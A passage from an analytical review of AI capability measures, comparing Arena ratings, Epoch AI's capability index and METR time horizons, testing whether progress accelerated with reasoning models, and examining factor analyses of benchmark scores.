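The last row is the baseline that the horizon comparison lacks. Arena ratings predicted test performance with little more than half the error of release dates, so they contain information about it beyond the fact that newer models are better. They did nearly as well as an index made from the same kind of tests.

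Pimpale and colleagues also found that both the Arena rating and the composite index rose almost linearly with release date among the best models, with an R² above 0.91 in each case. This doesn't show that they rose at the same rate, since Elo points and index points are different units.

A rating can show progress over years only if voters' judgments stay comparable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, checked this with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters became harder to please, and in the 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat.

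That is reassuring for pairwise ratings, but if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie, pickier voters will shrink the rating gap between two unchanged models. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of the votes that pick a winner, and such votes fall from 80% to 72% of the total. Its lead would drop from about 115 Elo points to 103.

### Models on which the measures disagree

Compared with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with Arena's voters than on METR's tasks. *What is LMArena actually measuring*, a LessWrong post, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena rating as 1,455, slightly above GPT-5's 1,442 on its high setting. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 145.8, four points below GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdko noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon was only 39 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

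The ECI and the time horizon also rank Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in opposite orders. Claude Opus 4 has an ECI of 143.0, nearly three points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a longer horizon of about 80 minutes. If the horizon doubles with every five ECI points, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have had a horizon of about two hours, three times what METR found.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the opposite case. In April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison complained on his weblog that the model, one of his favourites, was only 20th on Arena. Yet just four of the models released by then score higher on the ECI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon was longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

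Much of this disagreement probably arises because the measures test different skills. METR's tasks are mostly programming, at which Anthropic's models are relatively strong, while Arena visitors ask about whatever they like. The private testing that Singh and colleagues documented could also have raised some models in the Arena rankings and lowered others.

The LessWrong post suggests another explanation, that Arena rewards persuasive answers. It notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 71 points higher than its release date would predict, and DeepSeek's R1 43 points higher, and that both did badly on tests of whether a chatbot reinforces users' delusions. But GPT-5 was also 36 points above its predicted rating, and the post acknowledges that changes to the leaderboard could have raised every model's rating. A shift in the scale would add the same amount to each rating, so it could explain the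 36 points the three models have in common but not Gemini's other 35. Persuasiveness might explain those, but so might ordinary skill at the things visitors ask for.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) produces pairwise ratings without relying on human taste, by having models play games against each other. In chess, Gemini 3.5 Flash is rated 1,343 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,245, so Gemini should score about 64% against it. Their confidence intervals don't overlap. On the ECI, however, GPT-5.5 is four points ahead. The chess result is objective, but it measures a much narrower skill than the ECI or Arena votes do.

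### Whether the ratings rise at the same pace

No published study appears to compare the growth rate of Arena ratings with that of the ECI or time horizons. The available figures allow only a rough comparison.

The trend line in the LessWrong post, based on the work of Pimpale and colleagues, rises by 159 Elo points a year. At that rate, voters should prefer a new top model to one from a year earlier about 71% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average model on the site improved at a similar rate. They calculate that an average model from August 2024 should score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, which is a gap of 220 points in 15 months, or 176 a year.

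Dividing 159 Elo points a year by roughly three horizon doublings a year gives about 54 points per doubling, but this conversion also assumes that the two measures match. It is more useful to ask whether Arena ratings have kept rising at their earlier pace while the other measures kept to theirs.

Pairwise ratings and the ECI may no longer be rising in step. On the leaderboard that Chiang and colleagues introduced, the top score rose by 73 points in 16 months, from 1,455 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,528 for Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of October 2026. That is about 54 points a year, a third of the earlier rate. The old trend line would have put the top score at about 1,600. The best ECI score shows no such slowdown. It rose by 15 points between June 2025 and June 2026, from 147.5 for o3-pro to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5.

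This comparison uses only two Arena scores, and the leaderboard has changed over the years. It now ranks models separately for different kinds of task, and its default ranking adjusts for the style of the answers. Either change could affect the size of the gaps between models.

If the slowdown is real, the visitors' questions may be part of the cause. When two models answer a simple question well, the vote between them is close to a coin flip, even if one would be much better at a week-long programming job. The rating has no maximum, but easy questions could still slow its rise. Rerating old and new models on hard prompts alone, with the same scoring rules, would test this. If easy questions are slowing the rise, the gaps between recent models should be wider on the hard prompts.

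## Whether the measures speed up at the same time

Two Arena scores are too few to show a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test on four other measures. Progress on three of them sped up around the time companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

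Measures speeding up at the same time is better evidence than a shared upward trend, but it can still come from a flaw the measures have in common. Lewis argues that this may have happened in 2024.

### Epoch AI's test

Two of the four measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two itself. One was a mathematics index made from several tests, including FrontierMath and the much easier MATH Level 5. The other came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure:

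| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Line with an optional break | One straight segment or two | A possible change of pace at whichever date fits best |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
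| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Gains that compound |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at time t₀ |

Here y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation. The time horizons are expressed as logarithms, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and an upward curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

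A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the results up to a cut-off date, predicted the results after it, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated this. The first cut-off was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the typical prediction error over the next six months.

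Epoch AI also checked whether a few data points determined which curve did best. It reran the comparison with data points dropped one at a time or in blocks of 10%, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. It tried four ways of preparing the data. One used only models that set a new record, and another used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, partly so that a burst of small releases wouldn't look like fast progress. The broad conclusions were the same with all four.

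On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher than non-reasoning models and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. If horizons had been doubling every eight months, for example, they would now double every three or four. But several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in a single step, and it can't rule out that the pace is still increasing.

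A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. AI companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, at that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a real change in pace.

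The three measures that agree are not very independent of one another. FrontierMath results go into both the ECI and the mathematics index, and all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. A program can check most of the answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills without checkable answers.

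The test is also weaker evidence about timing than it seems. The reasoning split puts the break at the same models in every measure, so a good result wouldn't show that the measures sped up on the same date. The optional-break curve could find a separate date for each measure, but it wasn't the best predictor. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the ECI's faster trend from early 2024, and Lewis puts it in the middle of that year. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration, because o1 came out months later. Record-setting models are released too far apart to settle the date.

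Even if the timing matches, the cause could be any of several things. Epoch AI points out that companies started using more computing power to answer each question, more reinforcement learning, and long written reasoning, all within a few months.

### The case that the tests changed

Lewis doesn't dispute that the trends in the ECI and the time horizon both get steeper, but objects that in each case the testing switched to a different kind of test at about the time progress seemed to speed up.

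Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Adding these benchmarks to the ECI shifts the index towards what reasoning models do best, so their scores rise faster even if models are improving at the old pace in everything else.

The new benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes, α, about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope, so steeper slopes alone shouldn't distort it, but errors in the estimates would. According to the ECI formula, a model whose score on a benchmark rises from p₁ to p₂ has gained

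ΔC = [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))]/α

Going from 50% to 73% makes the numerator of this fraction about 1. If the true slope is 0.15, the gain is 6.7 ECI points, but using 0.10 in the fit would give 10 points for the same result.

Epoch AI's method does hold slopes down, to keep sparse data from producing extreme values. When Lewis switched this off, the ratio between the slopes of new and old benchmarks rose from 1.5 to about 2. If 2 is the right ratio, using 1.5 would exaggerate recent gains relative to older ones by about a third (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33). That is far too little to produce a two- to threefold speed-up, so most of Lewis's case on the ECI has to depend on the change in what the benchmarks test.

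Time horizons also combine different sets of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are short single actions from a collection called SWAA, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another called HCAST. When Lewis plotted the share of tasks passed against release date, the trend steepened at around 25%, where models have passed the short tasks and begin to pass the longer ones.

Long tasks can exaggerate small improvements because a model has to get many steps right in a row. If its success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-step task with no chance to correct mistakes rises from 12% (0.9²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰). METR's formula uses one slope for all of a model's tasks, so it can't allow for this difference between short and long tasks. Steady progress could therefore look like acceleration once models reach the long tasks.

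Lewis also gives an odd example of how badly one slope can fit both groups. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%, because a perfect record on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. This is good evidence that the slope fits poorly, but not good evidence that the poor fit produced the 2024 bend.

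WeirdML's result also fits Lewis's account, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and has no join between old and new tests that could create a false bend in the trend. But Epoch AI's explanation fits the result too, and Lewis calls the evidence for a shared artefact far from conclusive.

### How to tell an artefact from a real speed-up

The objection applies less well to the mathematics index, which contained only mathematics throughout, so a shift towards mathematics can't explain why it sped up. Lewis points out that the one older test in the index has a slope 30–40% lower than the others. Lewis also thinks the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's, but admits that the theory may be biasing this impression.

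Epoch AI's best-fitting curve depends on the type of model as well as the date, with separate lines for reasoning models and other models. If new tests had stretched the scale, they should have stretched it for every model that reached the same level, whether or not it was a reasoning model. The better fit of separate lines therefore suggests that something about the models changed. This isn't decisive, because nearly all of the strongest recent models are reasoning models, so a distortion at the hard end of the scale would also mostly affect them.

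It would therefore be misleading to treat the two readings as all or nothing.

Even if Lewis is right that the ECI has tilted towards reasoning, models did start improving faster at mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's conclusion isn't much broader than that.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis rules out the conversion of ability into minutes as another possible cause of the bend. The flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes could have distorted the trend, but their ability estimates, which don't use that conversion, follow almost the same path as METR's horizons. Their method still uses one slope for all tasks, so it doesn't test Lewis's claim about long tasks.

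Several checks would test that claim and the one about the ECI:

- METR's data could be refitted with one slope for SWAA and another for HCAST. If Lewis is right, most of the bend should disappear. Lewis notes that the original paper found a steeper trend on HCAST alone, but a steeper line may or may not have a bend in it.
- Epoch AI could recalculate the ECI from a fixed list of benchmarks that both 2023 and 2026 models have taken. A real acceleration should survive this, although few benchmarks are hard enough for the new models and easy enough for the old ones.
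- Researchers could run more pre-2024 models on WeirdML. That would supply the early results Epoch AI lacked, on tasks that haven't changed.
- Some models can answer with or without extended reasoning. Comparing the two settings on the same tests would show how much of the initial jump comes from reasoning, though not why later models improved faster.

### The trend since then

The faster pace has lasted. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten each year. The old doubling time of seven months multiplied it by 3.3. But Newsroom America reports that the doubling time on METR's previous chart was four months, or a factor of eight a year, so the update is weak evidence of further acceleration.

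The endpoints don't suggest one either. The longest horizon went from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This calculation ignores the models in between, and METR changed its tasks along the way, so the difference between 4.2 and 3.6 months means little.

Kinniment and colleagues also report results from METR's capability index, the MCI, and from tasks that require judgment and have no quick, automatic check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

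Models are getting better at such work. METR rated recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. It is unknown whether models' judgment began improving faster in 2024, as their programming and mathematics did.

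### Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, one model seemed to break the trend on one index but not on another. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the model's launch, estimates that Mythos Preview scored roughly 161 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and Opus 4.6 roughly 153. Anthropic had previously taken about six months to gain eight points.

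The size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the new trend begins. Anthropic calculated that if it began with Opus 4.5, growth rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of 4.28, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second estimate relies almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Even the eight-point rise read off the chart gives only about 48 points a year.

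Mythos Preview looked much more ordinary on the public ECI. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161, close to the existing trend. Todd adds that this estimate may be slightly too high, because Anthropic set its scale using a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did.

The two charts differ mostly in which models they compare with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chart uses earlier Anthropic models, and the converted chart uses the best models from every company. Todd suggests that the charts may differ because Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, but a commenter on Todd's post pointed out that both charts use the same Anthropic data.

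If a company has been behind the field, its new model can be far above the company's own trend and still be on the field's trend. Rough arithmetic suggests this happened with Mythos Preview. A straight line between the best public ECI scores of June 2025 and June 2026 (147.5 and 162.5) passes through about 157.5 in early February and 160 in early April. Opus 4.6, at about 153, was well below the line in February, and Mythos Preview was about a point above it in April. Todd also mentions catching up as a possible explanation, along with an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much bigger model.

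METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, at the limit of what its tasks can measure. Todd had predicted about 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had predicted 87. METR's estimate is compatible with both predictions, but also with no acceleration at all, because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours and two months of growth at a 3.6-month doubling time would bring that to 17.6.

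The 80% horizon is more informative because it was still within the range METR could measure. Todd gives it as about one hour for Opus 4.6, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, an increase of 1.6 doublings. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that 80% horizons had been doubling every three to four months, so this was five to six and a half months of progress in about two. This supports a jump between the two models, but both horizons are uncertain, and Opus 4.6 may have been slightly below trend.

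A single jump in scores does not show that the trend has sped up. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, fit Anthropic's earlier trend. Claude Fable 5 set a new public record in June, but its score was only a point or two above the converted score for Mythos Preview.

By November there was more evidence of a lasting change at Anthropic. In its assessment of the company, discussed later with other internal data, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. That fit implies some lasting acceleration, but less than METR's headline figure. More models released after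 the jump would make the slope easier to estimate.

### A break in text prediction

The newest disagreement involves perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's perplexity data show a recent break from trend, but the ECI and METR's MCI don't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a note METR published on 5 December.

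METR's possible explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text one piece at a time, while a model taking a benchmark can often write pages of reasoning before it answers. A model could therefore become much better at prediction without gaining as much from writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark scores would rise less than expected from its perplexity.

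METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same benchmarks with several limits on how much they may write. If METR is right, the new models' lead should shrink as the limit rises.

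## Factor analysis of benchmark scores

The ECI's single score is a good summary only if benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order, and factor analysis is the standard way to check. Psychologists developed it after Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general ability, known as *g*.

Researchers now run the same analysis with AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They nearly always find a strong general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in the scores. The factor could reflect one underlying ability, or it could appear simply because newer models are better at everything.

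### From correlations to factors

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then treats each rescaled score z as

z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e

The f's are the model's strengths on a few hidden dimensions, or factors. Each λ is a loading, which measures how much the benchmark depends on one factor. The last term, e, covers whatever is specific to the benchmark, including noise.

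Nobody can observe the factors directly, so the analyst infers them from the correlations between benchmarks. If there is only one factor, the correlation between benchmarks A and B should equal the product of their loadings:

r_AB = λ_A × λ_B

Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C reproduce all three correlations. The square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variance that comes from the factor, which here is 81% for A, 64% for B and 49% for C.

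Three benchmarks are too few to test whether a single factor explains the scores, because one factor can fit almost any three positive correlations. Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations, and a single set of 12 loadings may fail to reproduce them. The analyst can then add a second or third factor. With more than one factor, many sets of loadings fit equally well, so analysts choose a set that is easy to interpret. They name each factor after the benchmarks that load on it most, so a label such as "reasoning" is their interpretation.

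Many papers use principal component analysis instead. A principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, and the first one has the weights that give it the largest possible variance. It has no e term, so it mixes what the benchmarks share with the quirks and noise of individual benchmarks. In the three-benchmark example, the factor accounts for 65% of the total variance and the first principal component for 76%. Some studies report a factor's share of common variance, which leaves out the e terms. Percentages from different papers therefore often aren't comparable.

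Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied factor analysis and principal component analysis to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Only 13 of the models had Arena ratings. Among those, the average of a model's factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its Arena rating, compared with 0.28 for the version based on principal components. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86.

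### How many factors to keep

Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is parallel analysis, which compares the real table with tables of random numbers.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), for example, uses data from a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of them one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results rely on those.

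A principal component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for. Each of the 12 rescaled benchmarks has a variance of 1, so their total variance is 12. The first component in Zhu's data had an eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79% of the total, and the second had 0.91. Random tables of the same size also produce some large eigenvalues, because a few columns correlate by chance. In 95% of them, the largest eigenvalue was below 1.79 and the second largest was below 1.57. Only the first component in Zhu's data exceeds its threshold, so parallel analysis keeps one factor.

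The benchmarks may still have other things in common. The first component left only 2.47 units of variance for the other 11, and the second would have needed nearly two-thirds of that to pass. A different statistical criterion, which favors adding factors as long as the fit improves enough to justify the extra loadings, gives four factors on the same data.

Early studies also disagreed about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two of them. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 language models and named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The following year, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found one general factor common to every test, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

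Maimon's team used looser rules than parallel analysis and kept eight factors. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used parallel analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks and kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Kearns used it on 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and kept five factors. Parallel analysis can detect much smaller factors in a table with thousands of rows because chance patterns are weaker there.

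The number of factors therefore depends a lot on the rule and the data, but studies keep finding a strong first factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found one, along with smaller factors specific to each benchmark, using individual questions from six benchmarks and more than 4,000 open models. But some of the paper's more flexible statistical models still fitted well after the researchers assigned the questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to what it measures beyond the general factor.

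### How much of the agreement is release date

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common, and the median was 0.73. The medians for same-field and different-field pairs differed by only 0.11, so subject matter made little difference.

Epoch AI cautions that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, while METR's time horizons go back to 2019, so Fiction.liveBench scores are more likely to diverge from those of other tests.

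For a single pair of benchmarks, date adjustment takes one formula:

adjusted r = (r_AB − r_A r_B)/√((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²))

Here r_A and r_B are the two benchmarks' correlations with release date. If both are 0.7, controlling for release date lowers a correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks to 0.47. If both are 0.8, the correlation falls to 0.25. A median correlation of 0.73 could therefore come mostly from release dates.

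Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adjusted for release date in the scores of 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the date trend removed, all ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, so models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others. The first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still retained only that component.

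Zhu's larger data set gives a similar result. Release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the general factor is, because a single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance before date adjustment and 59.6% after it.

That drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The miss hardly matters, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, and Zhu now says the threshold was based on a mistaken reading of Kearns's thesis. When the analysis included only one configuration for each of the 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points.

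The 74.5% depends on how Zhu scaled the scores. It rises to 94.5% when ranks replace scores, and to 91.8% when a logistic transformation stretches out the scores near 0% and 100%. A similar transformation of Kearns's data lowered the first factor's share from 72% to 41%. The finding that the factor survives date adjustment is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

### Adjusting for size instead

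When Kearns removed the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the average rank correlation between the 19 kinds of task fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers publish parameter counts for open models but usually not for the leading commercial ones, so Zhu used release date instead.

| Study | Data | Removed | Measure of agreement | Before | After |
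|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 kinds of task | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Model size and release date are different explanations for the general factor. Companies often release a large model and a small one at about the same time, and the large one usually does better on everything. Adjusting for date doesn't remove this difference, which helps to produce a general factor but has little to do with progress over time. Kearns's result suggests that size is only part of the explanation.

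Adjusting for date and size together would be more informative. Zhu tried this on 58 models with known training compute, which is closely related to size. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The general factor remained in both cases, but with so few models, the difference between the two drops could easily be noise.

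### Whether tests of paid work stand apart

Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid work: GDPval, which covers professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which an agent uses a computer's command line; and two tests of AI agents that serve simulated customers. Zhu calls these the economic benchmarks and checked in two ways whether they measure something the others don't.

The first check was whether the four economic benchmarks form their own factor after date adjustment. Parallel analysis keeps only one factor, so by that criterion they don't. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on that factor at 0.82, and a test of general knowledge loaded on it at 0.69, so "economic" is a doubtful name for it.

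As a second check, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, testing only on configurations left out of the fit. The simplest predictor was a configuration's average score on those 11 benchmarks. Zhu compared it with three factor scores, using ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting.

| Predictor | Share of variation explained in the hidden benchmarks |
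|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

Three factors did slightly better than the average, reducing the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. The improvement was just as large with one configuration per model.

The gain also depended on the method. The elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same gain, but with two methods based on decision trees the three factors did worse than the average, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear results because the tree methods predicted less accurately overall and had only 96 rows to learn from. Even so, the extra factors carry at most a modest amount of information.

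That information is not specific to paid work either. On the eight other benchmarks, three factors beat the average by 0.048, slightly more than on the economic ones. For each economic benchmark, the 11 predictors included the other three. To test whether academic benchmarks alone can predict performance on simulated work, Zhu would have had to hide all four economic benchmarks at once.

The largest difference in the table is between the first two rows. A model's average on other tests predicted its economic scores far better than its release date and scale did, so the agreement between benchmarks isn't just a shared upward trend. But GDPval and the other three are tests, so this result doesn't show that any of them predicts what happens at work.

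### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general factor. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The weights that Epoch AI lists for it are all positive and similar in size, so it is close to a plain average of the scores. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce.

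Models score high on the second component if they are good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, from the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

METR's tasks may depend more on this second component than most benchmarks do, which could help explain why Claude Opus 4 had a longer time horizon than Gemini 2.5 Pro despite a lower ECI.

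The result is tentative. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, a method that can exaggerate patterns already in the data. The component is also statistically borderline, but it matches Anthropic's well-known focus on coding agents, which makes it more believable.

### One ability, or many improving together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

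Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether a general factor in people's test scores reflects a general ability. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests overlap in the ones they use, scores will be correlated and a general factor will appear even without a general ability. AI models also share much of their training data, as Krakauer notes, and that could make their scores rise together too.

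Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If one ability drives the scores, progress on benchmarks should carry over to work that nobody has tested or trained for. If developers are improving each skill separately, progress may stop on any skill they stop funding, even while scores on every published benchmark keep rising.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, though training on one skill could still improve others.

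Hardy and colleagues' results also suggest separate abilities. After accounting for the general factor, they found that models tuned to follow instructions did better on a test of instruction-following but tended to do worse on MuSR, a test of informal multi-step reasoning. The MuSR result was much less stable than the instruction-following result. People had chosen how to tune each model, so the tuning may not have caused either difference.

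Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to doing this when they adapted three psychological tests for AI models: pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as expected in the deep world.

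But the picture version of the pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Models did worse on images than on text in all three tests, so this version may have measured the ability to interpret images more than reasoning. With only ten models, the 95% interval around 0.09 is also wide, from about −0.6 to 0.7. All three tests are decades old and widely described, so they may not have been new to the models.

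Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. The second group contained only four models, so one or two unusual ones could account for the apparent change.

### What a general factor can say about a trend

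A general factor that remains after adjusting for date is good evidence that benchmark scores have something in common besides rising over the same years. It makes a composite index a reasonable summary of test performance and means that adding or dropping one benchmark shouldn't change the ranking of models much.

Factor analysis can't support a particular growth rate because it doesn't supply the constant unit that a growth rate needs. Its first step rescales every benchmark to the same mean and spread, which removes information about how fast each one rose. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Two benchmarks could differ that much and still have a correlation of 1.

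Factor analysis cannot show that the scores track anything outside the tests, because it uses only test scores. Training models to do well on tests in general could produce just as strong a general factor as making them more useful.

In people, *g* predicts job performance and educational attainment. Psychologists established this by comparing test scores with people's outcomes at work and in education, because factor analysis alone could not have shown it. Making the same comparison for AI requires data on work done with and without AI.

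## Real tasks judged by people instead of automatic tests

In some studies, an AI system does a whole realistic job alone and people decide whether the result is good enough to use. These studies come closer to real work than benchmarks do, but they can't measure uplift, because nobody works with the AI. They are most useful for checking whether automatic tests overstate what models can do and whether the overstatement is growing, since only a growing overstatement would make progress look faster than it is.

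### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reports on an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from METR's trial of experienced programmers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR ran the agent's code against tests the agent never saw, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

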